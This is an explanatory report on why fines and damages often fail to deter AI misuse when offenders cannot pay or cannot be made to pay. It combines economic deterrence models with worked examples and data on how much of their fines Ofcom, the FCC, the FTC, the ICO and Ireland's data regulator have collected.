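# Judgment-Proof Actors and the Limits of Fines as Deterrents for AI Misuse

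## What does it mean to be judgment-proof, and who is in this position when AI is misused?

By October 2026, Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, had collected less than 2% of the fines it had imposed under the Online Safety Act, the country's law on harmful online content. It had fined 11 providers a total of over £7 million and received £135,000 from two of them, according to a letter from its director for online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). The Act covers online services in general, not only those built on AI. But Ofcom had mostly pursued small services based overseas, and many of the businesses that sell AI for abusive purposes are also small and based overseas.

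A fine deters only someone who expects to pay it. Lawyers and economists call people and companies that need not expect to pay "judgment-proof." *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to anyone "unable to pay fully" what the law holds them liable for. Some writers reserve it for people who own nothing, but Shavell's definition also includes a company that could pay only nine-tenths of its liability. Regulators need a still wider definition, because some offenders have the money but can't be forced to pay. A judgment-proof actor is therefore one that can't pay, or can't be made to pay, the full amount a court or regulator orders.

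Courts and regulators mainly order two kinds of payment, fines and damages. A fine is money owed to the state for breaking a rule; US law often calls it a civil penalty or a forfeiture. Damages go to the victims and normally depend on the size of the harm. A company can be judgment-proof against one and not the other. A firm with £1 million in the bank can easily pay a £50,000 fine, but if its victims win £20 million in damages, most of them may get nothing.

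After a regulator fines a company, it still has to collect the money. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes how this works in the UK. The company gets a reasonable time to pay, at least 28 days. If it does not pay, Ofcom can ask a court to confirm that the company owes the sum. The confirmed sum is a judgment debt, and Ofcom can then get court orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the company's UK assets. The amount that can be collected depends on the offender's reachable assets, the part of its wealth that the enforcing authority can in practice get at, which may be far smaller than its total wealth. A company can own a great deal and still have no reachable assets if its bank accounts and equipment are all in a country whose courts will not recognise the judgment.

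An unpaid fine does not always mean that the offender is judgment-proof. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces privacy law for many of the large technology companies, has collected an even smaller share of its fines than Ofcom. It has levied about €4.5 billion and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Yet Google, one of the companies it has fined, is among the richest in the world. An Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, which can take years, but the company can still be made to pay once the fine is confirmed.

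In the economic account of deterrence, a would-be offender compares the gain from breaking the rule with the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose someone expects to earn £50,000 from an unlawful website, and the fine is £200,000. If the regulator always collects, the site loses money. If the regulator identifies half of such operators and collects from one in five of those, the chance of paying is one in ten, so the expected fine is only £20,000 and the site is worth running. Reachable assets also cap the amount at stake. An operator with £10,000 within the court's reach risks at most £10,000, however large the fine.

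The gains are substantial, though not enormous by the standards of the technology industry. The best-documented trade of this kind is in nudification tools, AI services that turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the trade may be worth up to $36 million a year. Not everyone who misuses AI compares expected values, and a man who makes a fake nude of a former partner out of spite almost certainly doesn't. The account fits people who run a service for profit much better than it fits many of their customers.

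### Five ways to be judgment-proof

Economists long treated offenders who are never caught and offenders who can't pay as the same problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that writers had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and they propose separating failures of apprehension from failures of solvency. The regulator collects nothing in either case, but the remedies differ, since better detection doesn't help when the offender has no money. AI misuse requires a finer division into five categories, and a single offender can fall into more than one.

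The simplest way to be judgment-proof is to be poor. Someone might pay a few pounds a month for a voice cloner, software that imitates a particular person's speech from a short recording, and use it to phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice and beg for money. The police may find him and a court may rule against him, but if he rents a room and owns little more than a laptop, he has nothing worth seizing.

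Other offenders hide behind shell companies. A nudification site can trade through a company that exists only on paper, with a name and a bank account, while the people who profit stay out of sight. Griffiths describes online services that avoided enforcement by deliberately incorporating in places where the corporate register asks for little information. The owners may be making plenty of money, but the regulator has no one to serve with legal papers.

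A firm can also be out of reach without hiding. It can have a public name, a known address and money in the bank, but own no assets in the country that fined it. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, had paid none of roughly €100 million in European penalties when the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) investigated. Such a firm is easily mistaken for one that is too poor to pay. The difference matters because an out-of-reach firm can afford the fine, and it is protected only as long as it keeps its assets outside the country that imposed it.

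A start-up that causes harm may have spent the money it raised and be insolvent, with more debts than assets, by the time anyone wins a judgment against it. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had sued over the deaths and injuries of teenagers, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million and a baseline bid of $20 million for its assets. Unlike the man with the voice cloner, a failed start-up often could have paid something while it was causing the harm.

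The last type is a firm whose assets are small relative to the harm it can cause, even if it is large by ordinary business standards. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. He also gave smaller examples, such as a nightclub fire that causes losses greater than the owner's assets.

The equivalent in AI is a developer whose model contributes to a catastrophe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether the leading AI companies could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as a forecast of the damage. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. He thought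 bankruptcy was entirely plausible for many of the start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, because its investors might provide the money or might pull out. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he used company figures from the first half of 2025, which the fastest-growing start-ups have since far exceeded. But a disaster could cost more than $20 billion, so even a company that is rich by normal standards can be judgment-proof against the worst harm it might cause.

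Large companies are much more likely to be unable to pay damages than fines, because legislators tend to tie the maximum fine to the offender's size. Under the Online Safety Act, the maximum is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A very large company can pay 10% of its revenue, but the £18 million maximum also applies to a hobbyist's website with revenue of £40,000, which could not pay it. Ofcom need not seek anything near the maximum, but the statute allows it to fine the website hundreds of times its revenue.

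### From the model to the user

All five kinds of offender depend on other companies, many of which have money and a known address, so much of the debate about judgment-proof actors is about those companies' liability.

The chain begins with a model developer, which trains the AI system. A seller of access, often the developer itself and sometimes a cloud company or reseller, then rents the system out, usually through a programming interface that lets a customer's software send requests and get results back. Developers and sellers of access are the upstream providers, which supply the AI capability behind a harmful service. The application operator uses that capability to build a product, such as a nudification site or a voice-cloning app, and sells it to users. Intermediaries host the operator's site, list its app, carry its advertisements or process its payments, but they supply no AI.

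A case from November 2026 involved most of these parties. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED into more than 400 connected apps and domains, many of which posed as ordinary products such as language tutors and workout coaches. One app, Viefur, offered to turn pet photographs into portraits. When installed, each app sent a server data that included where the user had come from. The server then selected either the innocent version or a hidden interface for making sexual deepfakes of real people. Arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement was apparently one trigger for the hidden interface, so a reviewer who downloaded the same app by another route might have seen only the innocent version. The apps reached the public through Apple's and Google's stores. Apple removed 19 of them, and Meta said that it had banned the operator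 in 2025.

Less visible intermediaries also matter, because an operator who can stay anonymous to a regulator still needs accounts with them. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 candidate web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites hosting AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, including 38 devoted solely to such images. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that those 38 sites most often used Cloudflare for hosting, Google for security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail for email.

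The chain is sometimes shorter. When a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model at home, so there is no seller of access who could close their account. One company can also hold several positions in the chain. Google develops models, sells access to them, runs an app store and a search engine, and carries advertising, so "Google's responsibility" can mean several things with different legal consequences.

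European law already makes different demands of those who supply or use harmful AI tools and of the intermediaries that help people find them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited anyone from placing a nudification system on the market, putting it into service or using it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the same day, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to require Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how the apps reach people through their services and what they have done to limit this. The Commission can be certain of reaching these companies, while the operators who face the fines may be anywhere.

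### Careless and deliberate harm

Some of the harm that AI does is a mistake, and some of it is the product.

Companies that offer AI legal services can cause harm through carelessness rather than intent. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies with limited funds that can serve thousands of users at low cost. One systematic error, such as a misread filing deadline, could hit a large share of those users at once, and the company's assets might not cover even a fraction of their losses. The law needs to influence how many precautions the company takes, which economists call care, and whether and at what scale it offers the service, which they call activity. The aim is to keep the service available while making sure it takes precautions such as checking deadlines.

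An operator cannot make a nudification site safe by taking more care, because removing the harm would leave nothing to sell. The only choice worth influencing is whether the service runs. Deliberate offenders also plan around enforcement. A legal-services start-up is usually short of assets because it is young, whereas the operators Griffiths describes deliberately made themselves hard to collect from and could do so again after any change in the rules.

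Remedies that work for careless harm can be useless against deliberate harm. An insurer, for example, can charge a careless company less once it takes more precautions, but it can't offer that bargain to a business whose purpose is to cause injury. Shavell also notes that an insurance contract may be void if it covers conduct against public policy. His analysis is about accidents, so it applies more directly to careless AI companies than to people who mean to do harm. For people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, he points to criminal liability, above all prison, but warns that such punishment is costly for society to impose.

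The same image can involve both deliberate and careless actors. A user who uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudification app intends the result, and so does the app's operator. The company that rented out the underlying image model may not have wanted to serve either of them, but never built a filter. The new EU rules forbid the use outright and separately require providers of image tools to build in safeguards against producing such material. A provider that skips the safeguards has been careless about someone else's deliberate act, and it is often the only one of the three with assets that a court can reach.

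## Why does a bigger fine not help once the offender cannot pay?

Regulators catch only some of the people who break their rules, and the standard economic advice is to make up for this by fining the ones they do catch more heavily. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave the advice its modern form. Suppose an offence does harm worth h, and the authorities punish it with probability q. A fine equal to the harm is too small, because the offender expects to pay only q × h. Dividing the harm by the probability corrects this:

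F = h / q

If an offence does £10,000 of harm and the authorities punish one offence in twenty, the fine should be £200,000 so that the expected fine equals the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

Becker also saw that the state could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, since inspectors and courts are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, the state can catch half as many of them, double the fine and deter just as well. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this reasoning ends with a fine that takes everything the offender owns, which is the most any fine can take.

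Becker acknowledged that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he cited a study in which about half of the people convicted of misdemeanours could not pay. He suggested letting offenders pay in instalments, and using other punishments such as prison if instalments would still not raise enough.

The most an offender can lose is the smaller of the fine, F, and their reachable assets, y, written min(F, y). In the example above, someone with £40,000 in reachable assets faces an expected penalty of £2,000 for an offence that does £10,000 of harm, and doubling the fine doesn't change that. The regulator could restore the expected penalty to £10,000 only by punishing one offence in four instead of one in twenty, which would raise the enforcement costs that Becker wanted to reduce.

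### What the cap does to carefulness

Shavell's 1986 paper worked out how limited assets affect people who cause harm by accident. An injurer, meaning anyone whose activity might hurt others, chooses a level of care x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, and each extra unit of care helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society wants the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

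x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, whatever precautions it took. If it can pay in full, its own costs are the same as society's and it chooses the level of care that society wants. If it cannot, it minimises this instead:

x + p(x)min(y, h)

The model is about damages, but a fine that falls due whenever harm occurs has the same effect, with F in place of h.

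Take the operator of an automated legal service, and count everything in thousands of pounds. One systematic error would cost its users 1,000, or £1 million. Care here means the hours that the owner spends checking the system's work, with a money value put on the effort, so it does not use up the company's cash. The operator is risk-neutral, which means that it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 exactly like a certain loss of 10. Over a year, the probability of the error is

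p(x) = 0.1 / (1 + x)

With no care, the risk is 10%. Society's total cost is x + 100/(1 + x), where x is the level of care. More care is worthwhile until an extra unit cuts the expected harm by only one unit, which happens when (1 + x)² = 100. The best level of care is therefore 9, which lowers the risk to 1% and the expected harm to 10, for a total cost of 19.

Now suppose the operator has only 40 within the court's reach. It minimises x + 4/(1 + x) by choosing care of 1, which leaves a risk of 5%. It spends 1 on care and expects to pay 2, so its own cost is 3. The cost to society is 51, because the users still face a 5% chance of losing 1,000. With only 10 in reach, the operator takes no care.

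| Reachable assets | Care under strict liability | Risk | Operator's own cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| 40 | 1 | 5% | 3 | 51 |
| 250 | 4 | 2% | 9 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |

If Parliament multiplied the penalty for such errors by ten, the first three rows would stay exactly as they are.

The calculation does not include the operator's total wealth. A company with £50 million in foreign bank accounts and £10,000 in the United Kingdom belongs in the first row. It takes as little care as someone who owns £10,000 in all, so the users of the two services face the same 10% risk.

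A low chance of having to pay can produce the same carelessness as a shortage of assets. If a rich company's victims succeed in only one claim out of twenty-five, the company expects to pay 40 for an accident that does 1,000 of harm, so it chooses a care level of 1, just like the operator with 40 in reach. As Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) describe, the rich company's liability shrinks by a fixed proportion, while the poor operator's liability has a ceiling. Both have the same effect on care in Shavell's model, but a larger award affects them differently. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, applies the same multiplier to damages that Becker's argument applies to fines. Multiplying the award by twenty-five brings the rich company back to a care level of 9, provided that it can pay the 25,000, but doesn't change the care taken by the operator with 40.

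Companies that sell AI legal services may well have both problems. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out that people who turn to AI because they can't afford a lawyer would need a lawyer to sue over its mistakes, and that many providers limit their liability in their terms of service. If a court can reach only 40 of a company's assets and users win only one claim in four, the company expects to lose 10 per accident and therefore takes no care.

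### Too much activity and too little insurance

Limited assets can also lead an owner to run a service that society would be better off without. Suppose the service brings its owner a benefit of 10. Even a careful operator would impose a total cost of 19, so the service should not open. But an owner with only 40 in reachable assets faces a cost of 3, so it opens the service anyway. If the benefit is 30, the service is worth having if it is run carefully. This owner will run it carelessly, though, at a cost to society of 51, so people would again be better off without it.

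An insured operator could pay its victims in full, but Shavell found that people with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the worked example the proportion is 96%. Even if the insurer could check the operator's care and charged no more than the expected claims, full cover would cost 10 a year on top of the 9 spent on care, whereas an uninsured operator pays 3. A risk-neutral operator never buys cover on these terms. Shavell showed that even a risk-averse operator, which would pay extra to avoid a gamble, buys none if its assets fall below a certain level. This is one argument for making cover compulsory.

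### Why negligence holds up better

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than the required level of care, which lawyers call due care. Suppose the courts set due care at 9. An operator that spends 9 on care owes nothing if an accident happens, so it compares 9 with the lowest cost it could expect to face by taking less care.

An operator with 40 to lose remains careless, because carelessness costs it only 3. With 250 to lose, its best option short of due care is care of 4, which costs 4 plus a 2% chance of losing 250, or 9 in total. Due care also costs 9, so from that point on it is at least as cheap. Negligence therefore produces care of 9 from an operator with 250 to lose, while strict liability produces only 4 and does not reach 9 until the operator has 1,000 to lose. The rules differ because meeting the standard of care removes liability altogether under negligence,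 while under strict liability each extra hour of checking only makes a payment slightly less likely.

Summers (1983) had already analysed this advantage in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*. As Shavell acknowledges, Summers used a simpler model, with risk-neutral injurers and no liability insurance.

A negligence rule does much less to control whether an operator opens at all. An operator with at least 250 in reachable assets takes due care and pays nothing for accidents, so it opens whenever the service is worth more than 9 to it, although society bears a cost of 19. This problem arises even when the injurer is rich, because a careful injurer does not pay for the harm that remains.

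A careless defendant can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this defence makes carelessness cheaper and can eliminate negligence's advantage in encouraging care, as it does in the worked example. Even with due care there is a 1% chance of an accident, so a careless operator pays only for the risk above 1%. With 250 in reach and care of 4, the operator escapes liability for half of its accidents, and its total cost falls from 9 to 6.5, below the 9 it would bear with due care. It now needs 1,000 in reach before it will take due care, the same as under strict liability.

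Courts also need more information to apply a negligence rule. They have to work out what due care is and observe how much care the defendant took, whereas under strict liability they need only measure the harm. For an AI product that is a few months old, there may be no settled practice to use as a comparison.

### When the harm is the product

The operator of a nudification site chooses only whether to run it, and does so if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If g is the gain, running the site is worth g − q·min(F, y). A fine deters the operator only if

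q·min(F, y) > g

Here q is the probability that the regulator catches the operator and obtains an enforceable order, and y accounts for any difficulty in collecting the money.

Suppose that a site earns 60 a year, again in thousands of pounds. The fine is 200, but only 100 can be collected from the operator, and the chance of punishment is 20%. The expected penalty is therefore 20% of 100, or 20, which leaves an expected profit of 40. Raising the fine to 2,000 changes nothing, because the operator can still lose only 100. Better detection helps, but the chance of punishment would have to exceed 60% to deter the operator. If only 50 could be collected, even certain punishment would cost the operator less than the site earns, so no combination of fines and detection would be enough.

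A larger fine can still deter a richer operator. If the operator can pay 400 and the chance of punishment is still 20%, a fine of 200 gives an expected penalty of 40, and the operator keeps the site open. A fine of 400 raises the expected penalty to 80, and the operator closes it. Higher maximum fines therefore deter some people, but only those who could have paid more than the old maximum.

The harm to victims does not appear in the condition because the operator doesn't bear it, which in one respect makes the regulator's task easier. Becker's formula sets the fine at h/q so that an offence goes ahead when the offender gains more than the victims lose. Few people would want to allow that for fake sexual images of real people. To stop the activity entirely, the fine only has to exceed g/q, which is 300 in this example, even if the site does millions of pounds' worth of harm.

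The calculation assumes that the regulator acts too late to seize the site's earnings. Polinsky and Shavell make the same assumption for simplicity and note that it often fails. If the regulator can seize the year's earnings as well as the operator's other assets, the operator with 100 risks losing 160, and a chance of punishment above 37.5% deters it. But seizing the earnings does much less to deter someone who starts with nothing. That person can lose at most what the site made, so running the site still has a positive expected profit unless punishment is certain.

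### Where the model fails

Shavell treated care as effort, but AI companies pay for much of their care, such as outside testing and human reviewers. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, build on work by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a company would lose everything in an accident, any money it has already spent on care is money the victims cannot take. With a 10% chance of an accident, a pound spent on care therefore really costs the company only 90p. This discount can even lead a company to spend more on care than is best for society. *Judgment proofness and the choice between monetary and nonmonetary care* finds that giving injurers more assets can sometimes make society worse off.

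The discount hardly matters in the worked example because accidents are rare. Treating care as spending raises the care taken by the operator with assets of 40 only from 1 to about 1.02. The discount would matter more for an activity that causes an accident half the time.

Shavell's model also assumes that care makes an accident less likely, not less severe, so it is too optimistic about precautions that limit the damage. For example, a legal service could release a new version to a few users at first. Suppose this would cut the harm from 1,000 to 500. An operator that can pay only 40 gains nothing from the change, since it would lose 40 in either case. It benefits only from measures that bring the harm below 40, so it may ignore cheap precautions that would spare hundreds of people.

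The simple version also overstates the effect of lawsuits because it leaves out the cost of suing. Miceli and Segerson find that an injurer takes no care at all if its assets are no greater than the two sides' combined legal costs, since nobody would gain by suing it. Legal costs of £40,000 would therefore reduce the care of the operator with £40,000 from 1 to 0. A regulator may be willing to bring a case that loses money in order to make an example of someone, but most private claimants are not.

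In the model, victims are strangers to the injurer, whereas users of a legal service are its customers. Shavell explains in his 2008 survey that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to take care even without liability. This incentive is probably weaker for legal advice than for most products, because people who need the advice have difficulty judging it. It does not protect someone whose photograph a stranger uploads to a nudification site.

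Real people are also less neutral about risk than the operator in the example. Many would worry more about a small chance of losing everything than the average loss suggests, and they would take more care. But Becker inferred that offenders tend to like risk, citing studies of seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of the punishment. If that is also true of people who misuse AI, heavier fines are a poor substitute for better detection even when the offender can pay. Careless companies may misjudge the odds. Trout argues that overconfidence is common in an industry with so many venture-backed start-ups, and a founder who thinks an accident is impossible will not respond to the penalty for causing one.

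In practice, an owner partly chooses which assets a fine can reach. Treating those assets as fixed is the assumption that matters most for policy. A company can move money abroad, or borrow against its assets so that lenders have first claim on them in a bankruptcy. Che and Spier (2005) analyse this use of borrowing in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* and find that entrepreneurs borrow more in this way than is good for society.

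Larger penalties give a company more reason to hide its assets. In the worked example, a company with 1,000 in reach bears a cost of 19. Moving all but 10 out of reach cuts that cost to 1, which saves 18 a year. If the company instead has 5,000 in reach and the penalty for an accident is 5,000, its cost is about 44, and hiding all but 10 saves about 43. Suppose the lawyers and shell companies needed to hide the money cost 30 a year. At the lower penalty, the company would leave its assets in place and spend 9 on care. At the higher one, it would hide them and stop taking care, and the risk to its users would rise from 1% to 10%.

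## How much of what regulators impose is collected?

A few regulators have published enough to show how much they collect of what they impose. Their totals don't separate AI misuse from other offences, so the closest evidence comes from fines on offenders who operate similarly, such as owners of offshore websites and people who make illegal robocalls.

### Ofcom's record

Ofcom's collection rate of less than 2% is based on 31 fines on 11 providers, according to Griffiths's letter of 6 October 2026. There are more fines than providers because one investigation can lead to several fines. In February 2026, for example, Ofcom fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million for failing to check the ages of visitors to its pornography sites, and another £50,000 for not answering an information request on time. According to the media-law blog Inforrm, Ofcom also threatened a further £1,000 a day if one of the sites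 still had no age checks after a deadline.

Some press reports have confused the number of fines with the number of providers fined. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes one that says technology firms had paid "just two of the eleven fines," when eleven is the number of providers. Two of eleven providers is 18%, but they paid only 2% of the money because their fines were small, averaging £67,500. The nine that hadn't paid owed more than £750,000 each on average.

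The share of fines collected has stayed about the same while the total imposed has grown. Lloyd (2026), a government minister, told Parliament on 3 March that Ofcom had issued eight fines to five providers, totalling £2 million (*Online Safety Act 2023*). Ofcom had received payment for one, another was under appeal, and the rest were not yet due. That spring, LBC reported that fines totalled about £3 million and that Ofcom had received £55,000, all from the operator of a nudification site. By the end of June, Ofcom had imposed £6.1 million in fines, excluding daily penalties, on nine companies that were overseas or did not say where they were based, according to its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Those nine companies account for most of the total in the October letter.

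Until that letter, outsiders had only fragments like these. On 11 June Ofcom refused to disclose the total it had collected, because the Communications Act forbids it to disclose information about a particular business obtained through its regulatory work unless the business consents or another exception applies. It refused again in August, although the requester had offered to accept a broad range such as £100,001 to £1 million. Seven weeks later it gave the exact figure to the House of Lords.

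The August reply directed the requester to Ofcom's annual accounts, which contain a line for online safety penalties received. Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) lists £1.1 million for the year to March 2026. Dividing that by the £6.1 million gives a collection rate of 18%, about nine times too high. Even by October, providers had paid only £135,000 under the Online Safety Act, so most of the £1.1 million must have come from elsewhere, apparently from penalties under older rules for video-sharing sites.

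The accounts are more useful as a baseline, because they also cover Ofcom's penalties in telecoms, post and broadcasting. Ofcom issued £47.2 million in penalties in the year to March 2026 and collected £47.1 million. In the previous year it issued £34.7 million and collected £32.9 million. Nearly all the money came from telecoms and postal companies. The largest cause of the increase was a fine on Virgin Media for disconnecting vulnerable customers' telecare alarms while moving them to digital landlines. A company like that has assets in the UK and wants to stay in business there.

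The close match in the latest year is partly a coincidence. The £47.2 million appears to include Online Safety Act fines that hardly anyone had paid, so late payments of older fines must have made up the difference. But Ofcom has little trouble collecting from established domestic firms.

### Robocall fines in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has an even worse record with robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. From 2015 to early 2019 it ordered people who had broken the telemarketing law to pay $208.4 million. The government had collected $6,790 of that, or about one dollar in every 30,000, according to records that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Fox News republished.

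The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and runs the national Do Not Call list for people who do not want sales calls, had collected $121 million out of $1.5 billion since 2004, or 8%. The official in charge of the Do Not Call programme told the Journal that the agency was proud of that number. The $1.5 billion combines civil penalties with money that the FTC sought for fraud victims, so it is not strictly a total of fines.

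The FCC's later reports to Congress show no sign of improvement. The FCC issued no final robocall fines in 2022 and three between January and November 2023, totalling $421.3 million. The Justice Department, which has to collect unpaid FCC fines, recovered nothing over those 23 months in the cases the FCC had referred to it, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2023). The FCC said it did not know what the department had collected in other cases. In 2024 the FCC issued one more fine, $6 million for a robocall that used an AI-generated voice, and the government again collected nothing, according to the FCC's 2025 report.

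Older fines are also still outstanding. The 2025 report lists ten robocall orders that the FCC had referred to the Justice Department for non-payment, the first of them in August 2018. One is a $225 million fine from 2021, the FCC's largest at the time, for about a billion calls made in four and a half months.

Later sources give totals for what the FTC has collected, but not the amount imposed over the same period, so they don't provide a collection rate. National Law Review reports that the FTC's telemarketing cases had recovered over $178 million in civil penalties and $112 million in other payments. The law firm Orrick (2026), summarising an FTC report to Congress, gives a different total of nearly $400 million since the Do Not Call list began.

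### Nuisance calls and data breaches

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fines companies for nuisance calls, spam and failing to protect personal data. Unlike Ofcom, the ICO publishes a spreadsheet of every fine it has issued since 2010, showing which offenders have paid. Its overall collection record falls between those of the FCC and Ofcom's telecoms work. The Register's *Where's the money, Lebowski?!* (2019) counted 152 penalties since 2015, worth £16.6 million, of which up to £7 million remained unpaid. Claims-management firms, which the ICO had fined mainly for nuisance calls, had paid only £490,000 of £3.2 million.

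The SMS Works, a company that sells text-messaging services, found from the ICO's figures that offenders had paid 85% of fines for data breaches but only 23% of fines for nuisance calls. The same regulator collected both kinds of fine under the same country's laws, so the difference probably lies in who the offenders were. Many kinds of established business can suffer a data breach, whereas a nuisance-call company may own little besides its phone lines and a list of numbers. For January 2019 to August 2020, The SMS Works found an even lower rate for nuisance calls, 10.7%, but that figure covers only eight fines.

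The table puts these records together with the Irish privacy fines from the start of this report.

| Regulator and type of fine | Period | Imposed | Collected | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | To October 2026 | Over £7m | £135,000 | Under 2% | Griffiths |
| Ofcom, all industries | Year to March 2026 | £47.2m | £47.1m | Nearly 100% | Ofcom |
| Ofcom, all industries | Year to March 2025 | £34.7m | £32.9m | 95% | Ofcom |
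| FCC, robocalls and telemarketing | 2015 to early 2019 | $208.4m | $6,790 | 0.003% | Fox News |
| FCC, robocalls | January 2022 to November 2023 | $421.3m | Nothing in referred cases | 0% | FCC |
| FCC, robocalls | 2024 | $6m | Nothing | 0% | FCC |
| FTC, telemarketing (includes money for victims) | 2004 to early 2019 | $1.5bn | $121m | 8% | Fox News |
| ICO, all fines | 2015 to 2019 | £16.6m | At least £9.6m | At least 58% | The Register |
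| ICO, claims-management firms | 2015 to 2019 | £3.2m | £490,000 | 15% | The Register |
| ICO, nuisance calls | January 2019 to August 2020 | £1.3m | About £140,000 | 11% | The SMS Works |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | To 2026 | About €4.5bn | About €20m | 0.4% | The Irish Times |

### Why the percentages mislead

As the Irish fines show, a low collection rate can mean that offenders will never pay or only that they have not paid yet.

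Payment deadlines explain very little of Ofcom's low collection rate. Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine on a pornography provider on 4 September. Given the 28-day minimum, that fine fell due on 2 October at the earliest, four days before Griffiths wrote his letter. Leaving it out only raises the collection rate from 1.9% to about 2.2%. The eight fines that Lloyd described in March are a better test, because they were at least seven months old by October. Even if all of the £135,000 had come from those eight, Ofcom would have collected less than 7% of their value.

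On 9 July 2026 Ofcom confirmed that it had not started civil recovery proceedings over any Online Safety Act fine. Later that month it announced that it had begun work on pursuing the debts. The 2% therefore mostly measures what providers paid when Ofcom asked. No one yet knows how much more Ofcom could collect with court orders, though it may well be little from companies without UK assets.

Appeals can distort the figures much more than deadlines do. The ICO issued £33.8 million in data-protection fines in its 2025/26 financial year, and £18.3 million of that was still under appeal when it published its annual report, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). Even if every other company had paid at once, the collection rate would have been only 46%. *Almost £13m in data privacy fines have been left unpaid* (Fitri, 2022) found that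 41 of the 160 fines the ICO had issued since 2017 were unpaid because the company had either appealed or gone into liquidation. Companies in liquidation seldom pay in full, but a company that loses its appeal may well do so.

Recovering money from an insolvent company is also slow. The ICO warns that it can take several years, so unpaid fines accumulate. According to Decision Marketing's *ICO still owed nearly £26m in fines as appeals drag on*, the ICO was owed £25.9 million at the end of the 2023/24 financial year, although it had imposed only £15.6 million in fines during that year. The amount owed includes fines from earlier years, so the ratio of the two figures, 166%, is not an unpaid rate.

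The total imposed depends on whether proposed fines are counted. The FCC first proposes a fine and only later issues a final order, and headlines often report the proposal. In February 2022 it proposed a $45 million fine against a man and two companies that had sold health insurance by robocall, but its reports for the next two years list no final order against them. Even a final order does not require immediate payment. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue fines but required the option of a jury trial before the government can enforce payment. One option before Congress is to give the FCC more power to collect its own robocall penalties (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

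The collection rate also depends on how daily penalties are counted. At £1,000 a day, a website that ignores Ofcom for a year owes another £365,000. If Ofcom counted that money as imposed, its collection rate would fall even though it had collected no less.

A regulator can also lower its collection rate by setting larger fines. The FCC's robocall fines seem to depend mostly on the number of calls. One of the 2023 fines was $299,997,000 for 33,333 calls, or exactly $9,000 a call, and another was $116,156,250 for 20,650 calls, or $5,625 a call. If the people behind the 33,333 calls had $1 million in reachable assets between them, the FCC could collect at most about a third of 1% of the fine. If it had fined them $1 million instead, it could have collected the same amount, for a rate of 100%.

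Deterrence depends on how the payment compares with the offender's gain. An offender who pays 2% of a fine set at a hundred times their profit still pays twice that profit. But in practice, a 2% average rarely means that everyone pays 2%. For example, two of Ofcom's providers paid and nine paid nothing. The published records do not include the offenders' profits, so readers cannot tell from them how many of these businesses still made money after paying.

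One or two very large fines can also dominate a total. The SMS Works calculated that the ICO had collected £1.81 million of the £7 million it imposed between January 2020 and September 2021, or 26%. That figure excludes British Airways and Marriott, which owed £38.4 million between them and had agreed to pay in instalments. Including them would raise the rate to 89% if both paid in full, even with no further payments from the other offenders.

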